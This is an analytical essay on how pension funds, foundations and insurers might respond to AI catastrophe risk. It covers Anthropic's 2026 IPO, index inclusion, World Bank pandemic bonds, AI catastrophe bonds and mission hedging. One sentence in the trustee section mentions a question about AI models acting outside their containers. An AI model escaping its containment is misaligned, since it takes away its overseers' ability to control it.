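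In September, SOC Investment Group asked Anthropic to delay its IPO (*SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*). On October 21 it urged Goldman Sachs to postpone the sale, and it then sent similar letters to JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley. By November 10 it was addressing prospective buyers directly, urging caution instead of a delay.

Writing to the banks made some sense. In a sale like this, banks buy the shares from the company and resell them to investors. If the prospectus is misleading, American law lets buyers sue the banks as well as the company, unless the banks can show they investigated with reasonable care. A letter about a specific danger gives their lawyers something to check. But banks also earn large fees from a successful sale, and all three went ahead, with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley leading the sale.

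A much larger investor made a similar request. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, oversees pension funds that hold $330 billion for more than 750,000 city workers and retirees. On October 15 he wrote to Amodei, citing growing concerns about safety and security (AFP's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026)). Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reports that he wanted Anthropic to delay its listing until it had addressed its governance, safety and pace of development.

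Levine had little direct leverage because the city's existing stake was small. The Chinese news service Wallstreetcn, citing CNBC, reported that it was worth less than $10 million. That is about 0.003% of the pension funds' money.

His financial argument, as reported by the Chinese financial site JRJ (2026), was that a catastrophic safety incident after the listing could severely hurt the share price. This is true, but the larger loss would come from the incident's effect on the funds' other investments. Suppose the city's $330 billion were entirely in shares and eventually included Anthropic in proportion to its size, about 0.9% of the total value of the world's listed companies. If Anthropic's shares became worthless, the funds would lose about $2.9 billion. If the incident also cut the value of their other shares by 30%, they would lose about $98 billion more. They would lose nearly as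 much in total even if they had never bought Anthropic shares.

Delaying the listing would have protected the funds from the first loss for a while, but it probably wouldn't have made the second less likely, because Anthropic had enough cash to keep training models without selling shares. A delay would also have postponed some useful disclosure, since a listed company has to publish regular reports and can be sued if they mislead shareholders. A better argument for waiting is that a company usually has most reason to accept conditions just before it raises money. Levine and SOC could have asked for a specific safeguard, such as a published rule on who can stop a release, and urged other investors not to buy shares unless Anthropic adopted it.

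On the day of Levine's letter, Anthropic announced that it had given METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the same access as an employee. The letter probably didn't cause this, because Amodei had proposed putting outside auditors inside the leading AI companies the month before, with support from Altman and Musk. Rijo reports that Anthropic added text on AI safety to its filing in early November, but companies often revise a prospectus after comments from the SEC, so the letters may not have prompted the addition.

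After the prospectus revealed the share structure, Levine complained again, this time about shareholders' rights as well as AI risk. Al Bayan (2026), a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, reported the warning on November 2. Other public funds had reasons to welcome the listing. Hornstein's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* reports that some of the largest American public pension plans stood to profit from it. A trustee who expects her fund to profit from the listing is unlikely to campaign against it, even if she agrees with Levine about the danger.

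### How savers become owners without deciding to

Pension savers may soon own a little of Anthropic without anyone at their fund having chosen to buy it. If a fund tracks an index that Anthropic joins, the fund's manager has to buy the shares at the market price. State attorneys general made this point about OpenAI, warning that state pensions would probably be "forced buyers" of its shares.

Index providers have traditionally made new companies wait before adding them to an index. The S&P 500, for example, has required 12 months of trading and a record of profits. Anthropic might have trouble meeting the profit requirement, because its accounts for the first half of 2026 include a loss of about $80 billion. Mowshowitz explains that most of this loss came from revaluing notes that convert into shares, and that the business was bringing in more cash than it spent.

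Other indices can add large, newly listed companies sooner. MSCI, whose indices many pension funds use for shares outside their own country, can add a very large one after ten trading days. Under a "fast entry" rule that Nasdaq introduced in 2026, a newly listed company can join the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days if it would rank among the index's 40 largest members. Anthropic easily meets the size test and will reach its fifteenth day of trading around December 10.

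Most indices count only shares that the public can trade, so index funds will at first need to buy Anthropic only in proportion to those shares. At $97 each, the shares sold in November were worth about $109 billion, or 0.07% of the value of the world's listed shares. A $100 billion fund that tracked all the world's listed shares would buy $73 million of Anthropic's. If early investors and employees later become free to sell and the index counts Anthropic's full $1.3 trillion, the fund's holding would have to rise to about $870 million.

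Savers in index funds may pay more for shares than the institutions that bought in the original sale. A fund that bought at the first day's closing price paid 17% more than those institutions. However, the price may have risen partly because investors expected index funds to buy, and it may not stay at that level.

Some index providers limit unequal voting rights. Since 2017, FTSE Russell has required public shareholders to hold more than 5% of a company's votes. Anthropic's new shareholders hold close to that share. Such a rule works only if the provider enforces it against a trillion-dollar company, but a provider that excludes one of the world's biggest companies risks losing customers to a competitor that includes it.

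Pension trustees can still choose an index without Anthropic, and at first this would cost very little. If Anthropic's shares doubled in a year, a fund without them would trail the index by 0.07 percentage points, or by about 0.9 points once the index counted the whole company. But trustees would have to record their reason for the choice. For an American plan covered by ERISA, it would be much safer to cite the high share price than the risk that the company might end the world.

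### What a prudent trustee had to examine

The offer price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at $1.1 trillion, based on about 13.4 billion shares. That was roughly 16 times annualized third-quarter revenue, or about 20 times if the shares promised to employees were included. The company had gone from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Fast growth could justify the price, but a trustee deciding whether to buy needed a view on how long that growth would last, given how much Anthropic had promised to spend on computing.

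She also had to check how much of Anthropic the fund already owned. A fund with shares in Google held an indirect stake in Anthropic before the listing, and Nvidia and other suppliers depend partly on how much Anthropic buys. The Pensions Regulator's guidance on hidden exposure to AI applies directly here. If Anthropic can't pay for the computing it has ordered, its suppliers' shares will probably fall at the same time.

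Safety belongs in the financial analysis too, because one serious incident could bring lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests testing whether the authority to pause a release would remain if the company missed a revenue target. A trustee could ask Anthropic who had used that authority, what the pause had cost, and whether anyone had overruled it. She could also repeat Casar's unanswered question about models acting outside their containers. A large fund might get a meeting with the company before the sale, but most funds would have to rely on their asset manager.

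A trustee who considers only returns can reasonably conclude that the prospectus's warning about human extinction is no reason to avoid the shares. If extinction happens, the fund loses everything whether or not it bought them, and if it doesn't, they may do very well. The warning would be a reason to avoid them only if the fund's money made extinction more likely, and a $100 million purchase in a $93.5 billion sale would barely change that probability.

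British trustees could go further by using the two-part test. If they have good reason to think members wouldn't want to fund a company that itself describes such a danger, they may decline to buy its shares, since leaving out 0.07% of the market poses no risk of significant financial detriment. They would also have to consider that some members may prefer their pension to finance a developer that warns about the danger rather than rivals that say less about it, and that others may only want the returns.

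## Pandemic bonds and proposals that investors pay for prevention

Pension funds that can't outvote a founder, and achieve little by selling their shares, could instead spend money on reducing the danger themselves. Pension funds bought about $72 million of the World Bank's 2017 pandemic bonds, but these bonds paid investors to bear the risk of a loss once an outbreak was under way, and none of the money could go towards preparing for one. A trustee would find it much harder to justify paying for prevention than buying such bonds.

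### What the World Bank sold

The Ebola outbreak that began in West Africa in 2014 killed more than 11,000 people, and foreign money arrived late. Jim Yong Kim, then the World Bank's president, wanted a fund that would pay out automatically next time. His staff adapted the catastrophe bond, which insurers had used for decades to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors in these bonds receive high interest but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens before the bond matures.

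The World Bank sold $320 million of bonds in two classes. It also arranged $105 million of swaps, contracts that pay out on the same conditions, bringing the total cover to $425 million. The table combines the terms the World Bank (2017) announced with model results from *IBRD CAR 111-112*, an entry in the trade publication Artemis' directory of such deals.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Amount sold | $225 million | $95 million |
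| Diseases | Flu, coronaviruses | Ebola and related viruses, coronaviruses, three other fevers |
| Yearly interest above LIBOR, a benchmark rate | 6.5 points | 11.1 points |
| Modelled average loss per year | 3.57% | 7.74% |
| Share bought by pension funds | 14.4% | 42.1% |
| Most that holders could lose to a coronavirus | 16.67% | 100% |

(Artemis puts the interest 0.4 percentage points higher in both classes.) Investors wanted far more of the bonds than the World Bank had to sell. For a pension fund, the bonds were an ordinary investment with a high yield and a risk that the sellers described as unrelated to the stock market, so trustees could justify buying them without arguing that the purchase made the world safer.

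### Ebola and Covid-19

The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists what had to happen before a coronavirus triggered a payout:

- at least 250 cases, and 250 deaths in the countries that the World Bank serves,
- 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak,
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases,
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries, and
- exponential growth in cases across the World Bank's borrowing countries.

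Similar rules applied earlier to an Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and killed almost 2,300 people. By December of that year the death toll was high enough for a 30% payout on Class B, but the virus never killed 20 people in a second country, so the bonds paid nothing. The response did receive $50 million from a separate fund of donors' cash, which a committee could release without waiting for a formula to be met.

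The World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic on March 11, 2020. The first official calculation, on April 9, found that cases in the relevant countries weren't growing fast enough for a payout, perhaps because China's numbers were falling. The second, a week later, triggered the payout. The bonds and swaps provided $195.84 million for 64 countries, with each receiving between $1 million and $15 million. The countries had received all of the money by the end of September.

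Class B holders lost everything and Class A holders lost a sixth of their money. If the pension funds had kept all their bonds since 2017, they lost about $45 million of their $72 million, though nearly three years of interest offset part of the loss.

### Too slow, and perhaps too expensive

Olga Jonas, who worked on pandemics as an economist at the World Bank, told Bloomberg that the bonds' triggers had to be late and complicated to make a payout less likely (Alloway, 2020, *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped*). Investors would otherwise have wanted even more interest.

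Delay is very expensive in an epidemic. *The devil's in the detail*, a review of new ways to pay for pandemic response, quotes a World Health Organization estimate that an effective response to Ebola in 2014 would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that. The World Bank could fairly answer that when its bonds paid out, the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported Covid-19 cases, so the money came before the worst of the pandemic there. But that share may be too low, because those countries were doing very little testing.

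The complaint about cost is less clear-cut. The scheme paid out more than donors paid in premiums ($195.84 million against $107.2 million), but only because a rare disaster happened within three years. On the modelled figures, donors paid about $36 million a year for bonds and swaps that should together have paid out an average of about $21 million a year. A markup of two-thirds isn't outrageous for a new kind of insurance, as a Munich Re executive who worked on the scheme argued to Alloway.

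Jonas's better objection is that the World Bank didn't need insurance. It already had billions in emergency funds and could borrow cheaply. It planned to spend $160 billion on Covid-19 over 15 months, more than 800 times what the bonds and swaps provided. Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, compared the scheme to "me insuring my toaster". The World Bank dropped its plans for a second round.

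Investors also complained, because Covid-19 had cut the value of their shares and their pandemic bonds at the same time. Dirk Schmelzer, whose firm Plenum had bought some of the bonds, told Alloway that it would probably have bought more if the new ones excluded Covid-19. Any bond that covers a system-level risk exposes investors to such simultaneous losses. A universal owner already loses money in a pandemic, so it is one of the worst candidates to insure others against one.

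### Paying for losses and paying for prevention

The World Bank's rules barred countries from spending the money on preparedness. Even a country bordering an outbreak got nothing until it had cases of its own, although stopping the virus at the border would have cost much less than treating patients afterwards.

Vaccine bonds come closer to funding prevention. If a government promises the vaccine alliance Gavi $10 million a year for ten years, Gavi can normally spend only $10 million this year. Since 2006 the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm) has sold bonds against such promises so that Gavi can vaccinate more children now. It had raised about $9.7 billion by June 2024. But eleven governments have pledged to cover the repayments, and investors get their money back with interest. *The devil's in the detail* reports that academics who traced the money found that IFFIm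 brought aid forward without adding to it.

Neither pandemic bonds nor vaccine bonds set a precedent for a proposal that pension funds pay for prevention and don't get the money back. Investors in pandemic bonds took a risk, but they prevented nothing. Vaccine bonds did fund prevention, but investors only lent the money and taxpayers paid for it.

### A good investment that no fund will make

Suppose a programme to detect and contain new diseases costs $10 billion and prevents $100 billion of expected losses to investors. A fund that owns 0.5% of the affected assets would gain $0.5 billion, so it won't fund the whole programme alone. But eighty such funds could split the cost, each paying $0.125 billion for a net gain of $0.375 billion.

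But a fund that stays out while the other 79 go ahead still keeps the full $0.5 billion, and the others' bills rise by only $1.6 million each. If every fund reasons this way, nobody pays. The incentive is no better if the programme can grow with each contribution, because an extra dollar avoids $10 of losses but returns only five cents to the fund that gave it.

The funds could sign pledges that bind them only if all eighty join. In theory, a fund that refused would then give up $0.5 billion to save $0.125 billion. But the threat to cancel if one refuses isn't very credible, because the other 79 would still gain by going ahead, as would any group of more than 20.

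The example is also generous about size. If the affected assets are the world's listed companies, worth about $150 trillion, then 0.5% is $750 billion. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns more than that, but hardly any pension fund does. It would take 600 funds with $100 billion of shares each to reach the same 40% of the market, and the owners of the other 60% would gain $60 billion without paying anything. (A vote for a precaution at a company mostly avoids this problem, since every shareholder automatically bears part of the cost.)

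### How much society should spend

The case for asking investors anyway starts with governments' tendency to neglect prevention between crises, which Kim called a "cycle of panic and neglect". The World Bank and the World Health Organization have estimated that poorer countries need an extra $10.5 billion of aid a year to prevent and prepare for pandemics. Pension funds have members who won't retire for forty years, whereas most politicians face voters within five. Institutional investors also own nearly half of the world's listed shares, so in the worked example they would together gain about $47 billion.

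In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts with the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value saving a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US output per person. If the danger is one or two decades away, this would justify spending 5% to 10% of income a year to reduce it, provided the spending worked.

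To allow for the chance that it doesn't, Jones derives a simple rule:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*,

where *s* is the share of income to spend, *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk of extinction, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. With cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so society should spend a little under 2% of its income.

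The full model gives higher answers. Its main case assumes a 1% risk, of which spending could remove at most half, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. These estimates don't count benefits to future generations.

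One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That conclusion seems sound, but the 8.1% average deserves little weight because it depends on how likely Jones assumed each level of effectiveness to be. Nobody knows how much safety a dollar buys, so Jones gave nearly every possibility from useless to highly effective an equal chance.

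The estimate also doesn't apply to investors, because it is based on the value of people's lives. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $3,400 trillion, more than 20 times the value of all the world's listed companies combined. A trustee who counts only the portfolio would arrive at a far smaller number. Jones himself suggests taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research.

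### Should pension funds be asked to pay?

The legal objection is that a trustee can't show members a return. A small contribution from a British scheme might pass the two-part test, but an American workplace plan almost certainly couldn't make one. Supporters can answer that the sums needn't be large. If a $100 billion fund gave 0.01% of its assets, or $10 million, members would never notice. If all the pension funds in the 22 largest markets did the same, they would raise about $6.8 billion. This answers the worry about members' money well, but it doesn't solve free-riding, because the only reliable way to get every fund to contribute is to compel them, which would make the contribution a tax.

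Pension funds also know little about preventing catastrophes. Schmelzer said the investors who studied the pandemic bonds had "never looked at how the WHO responds to pandemic outbreaks". A fund could hire specialists to choose projects, as it hires asset managers. But while it can compare an asset manager's returns with an index every quarter, it has no similar way to find out whether a grant prevented a pandemic.

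Susan Erikson, a professor of health science, worries that pandemic bonds are a step towards financiers taking over responsibilities that belong to governments. People without pensions would have no say in which dangers got money. Supporters could reply that members can vote, as Dutch shop workers did on their fund's sustainability goals, and that the alternative may be no money at all. This reply is somewhat persuasive while governments do nothing, but a members' vote would still exclude most of the people at risk.

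Taxation deals with all of these objections better. If governments levied $10 billion on all the affected assets in proportion to their value, the fund with 0.5% of them would pay $50 million instead of $125 million and still gain $500 million. Governments can free-ride on one another too, but a big country has much less reason to. A country with a quarter of the affected assets would gain $25 billion from the programme, so it should be willing to pay the $10 billion alone.

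This suggests that a pension fund would do better to lobby for the levy than to pay for prevention directly. The levy would leave the fund $450 million better off, so lobbying would be worth up to $4.5 million for each percentage point it added to the chance of the law passing. Other funds could still leave the lobbying to someone else, but it costs little enough that one large fund might pay for it alone. Asking pension funds to pay for prevention directly makes sense mainly where governments have refused and the amounts are very small.

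### Companies that sell safety

Some safety work earns a profit, so a pension fund can support it by investing rather than donating. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, raised $50 million in April 2025 and another $150 million in February 2026. Irregular, which tests models for security risks, announced $80 million in September 2025. Specialist funds are much smaller. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, launched the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund in 2025 with plans to write cheques of about $100,000. These sums are all far smaller than the $93.5 billion that Anthropic raised in its share sale.

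These companies can sell only the kinds of safety that customers will pay for. A bank will pay for a test that stops its chatbot from leaking account details, because the bank would bear the cost of a leak. No customer has the same reason to pay for a slightly lower chance of human extinction, because nearly all of the benefit goes to other people. This free-riding problem leaves the companies without revenue for work that reduces extinction risk.

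The safety label can also mislead investors. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in 2024 to build a superintelligent system. Anthropic also describes itself as a safety company. An investor in either is mainly paying for more powerful AI, and has to trust that the developer will be more careful than others.

### Catastrophe bonds for AI

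Some ordinary insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies, while start-ups and a few specialist insurers try to fill the gap, according to Trout (2026) in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the government to help build a market for AI insurance. Insurance didn't fully cover even Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

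AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds funded by five leading AI developers, each paying about $10 million a year. Investors would want 10% to 14% interest, so these payments could support between $350 million and $500 million of cover. An independent index would score each developer's safety practices, and safer developers would pay less. This pricing is the main advantage over the pandemic bonds, because it gives developers a reason to prevent the disaster.

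At this size, the reason is weak. If each developer had $100 million of cover, paying the best rate instead of the worst would save it $4 million a year, which is about half an hour of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. According to the article, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, particularly if regulators made cover compulsory. Even then, the saving would equal a few hours of revenue.

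The choice of trigger raises the same problem as in 2017. A bond that pays only after a court awards damages could take years to do so. One that pays when an AI system gains access to a set amount of resources would be faster, but might pay after a harmless incident or fail to pay after some other kind of disaster. The article suggests that a lack of buyers would itself be a warning that the danger is greater than developers assume. The pandemic bonds give reason to doubt this. They sold easily partly because their triggers were so hard to meet, and demand for an AI bond might likewise depend more on its terms than on the danger.

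Bond prices would also leave out the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to repay or to sue. Levine (2025) makes the point about suing in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*.

No developer appears to have issued such a bond by December 2026, though the market has moved closer to one. Investors already hold bonds that cover cyberattacks, and Willard (2026, *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*) reports that the investment manager Man Group expects them to cope with more capable hacking models. In June the insurer AXA XL obtained $67.5 million of cover from the first catastrophe bond to include terrorism in the United States (Evans, 2026, *AXA XL's new catastrophe bond is the first ever to cover US*). Investors will evidently take on the risk of some disasters that people cause deliberately, at least in small amounts.

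### An insurer that developers own

A mutual insurer belongs to its customers, who share one another's losses. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Trout, Kvist and Dattani propose one for frontier AI developers. It would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research. Developers would have to help pay for damage caused by a careless rival, so they would want to know what their rivals were doing. Trout, Kvist and Dattani's company sells AI insurance, which gives them relevant expertise but also a commercial interest in the proposal.

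Of all the insurance proposals, this one comes closest to paying for prevention, and the companies that create the danger would pay. Pension funds would contribute only as shareholders, through slightly lower profits. Charging the companies also removes most of the free-riding, provided every developer has to join. If joining were voluntary and the standards were strict, the most reckless developer would have the strongest reason to stay out.

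Ben Gil Friedman (not the Alex Friedman who proposed the capital compact) proposes getting a similar effect through the courts. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) argues for making AI companies collectively liable for catastrophic damage, so that they monitor each other.

Either way, the money could run out. Since 1957, the United States has capped nuclear operators' liability at the insurance available to the industry, but Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability* that the cap does not limit the harm itself. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* therefore lists government backstops, along with a mutual and catastrophe bonds, as possible ways to cover the worst AI risks. The mutual and the bonds are both still only proposals.

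### Grants and mission hedging

Foundations are much easier to ask to pay for prevention than pension funds, because they exist to give money away and don't have to provide anyone's retirement income. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, so one with $10 billion already has to spend roughly $500 million a year.

Coefficient Giving, a large funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, opened a $40 million call for technical AI safety research in February 2025. That October, the OpenAI Foundation promised $25 billion for health and for protecting society against AI risks, but did not announce how much would go to each. These sums are large for a small research field, but even all $25 billion is less than a tenth of what Jones thinks the United States should spend in one year.

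A foundation that wants to pay for AI safety also has to decide what to own in the meantime. It could use mission hedging, a term from the economist Brigitte Roth Tran, which here means holding shares in AI companies rather than taking the more obvious course of avoiding them. The aim is to have more to spend if AI advances fast and the danger grows.

Suppose a $1 billion foundation expects a broad index fund to grow to $1.5 billion whether AI progress is fast or slow. AI shares would grow to $2.5 billion if progress is fast and shrink to $0.5 billion if it is slow. If fast and slow progress are equally likely, the two investments have the same average return. But if a dollar of safety work does three times as much good when progress is fast, the foundation would do a third more good on average by holding the AI shares.

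If a dollar does three times as much good when AI progress is slow as when it is fast, holding the AI shares does a third less good. That could easily be the case, because safety research takes years. A foundation that becomes rich just as dangerous systems arrive may be unable to hire enough researchers, or developers may have stopped listening. The hedge also fails if AI advances fast but competition wipes out the profits, or if the foundation waits to sell until an accident has brought the shares down.

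Owning the shares could also affect the foundation's judgement. A foundation with half its money in an AI developer might hesitate to fund that developer's critics. The worry that buying the shares speeds up AI matters less, because an ordinary purchase from another investor barely changes a company's cost of capital.

No good estimate exists of how much money funders hold for this purpose. But some are hedged, intentionally or not, including the OpenAI Foundation through its stake in OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If much of that goes to safety, it could exceed everything foundations have spent on the problem so far. The amount would depend heavily on Anthropic's share price, so the donors would have the most to give if the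 company kept growing fast.
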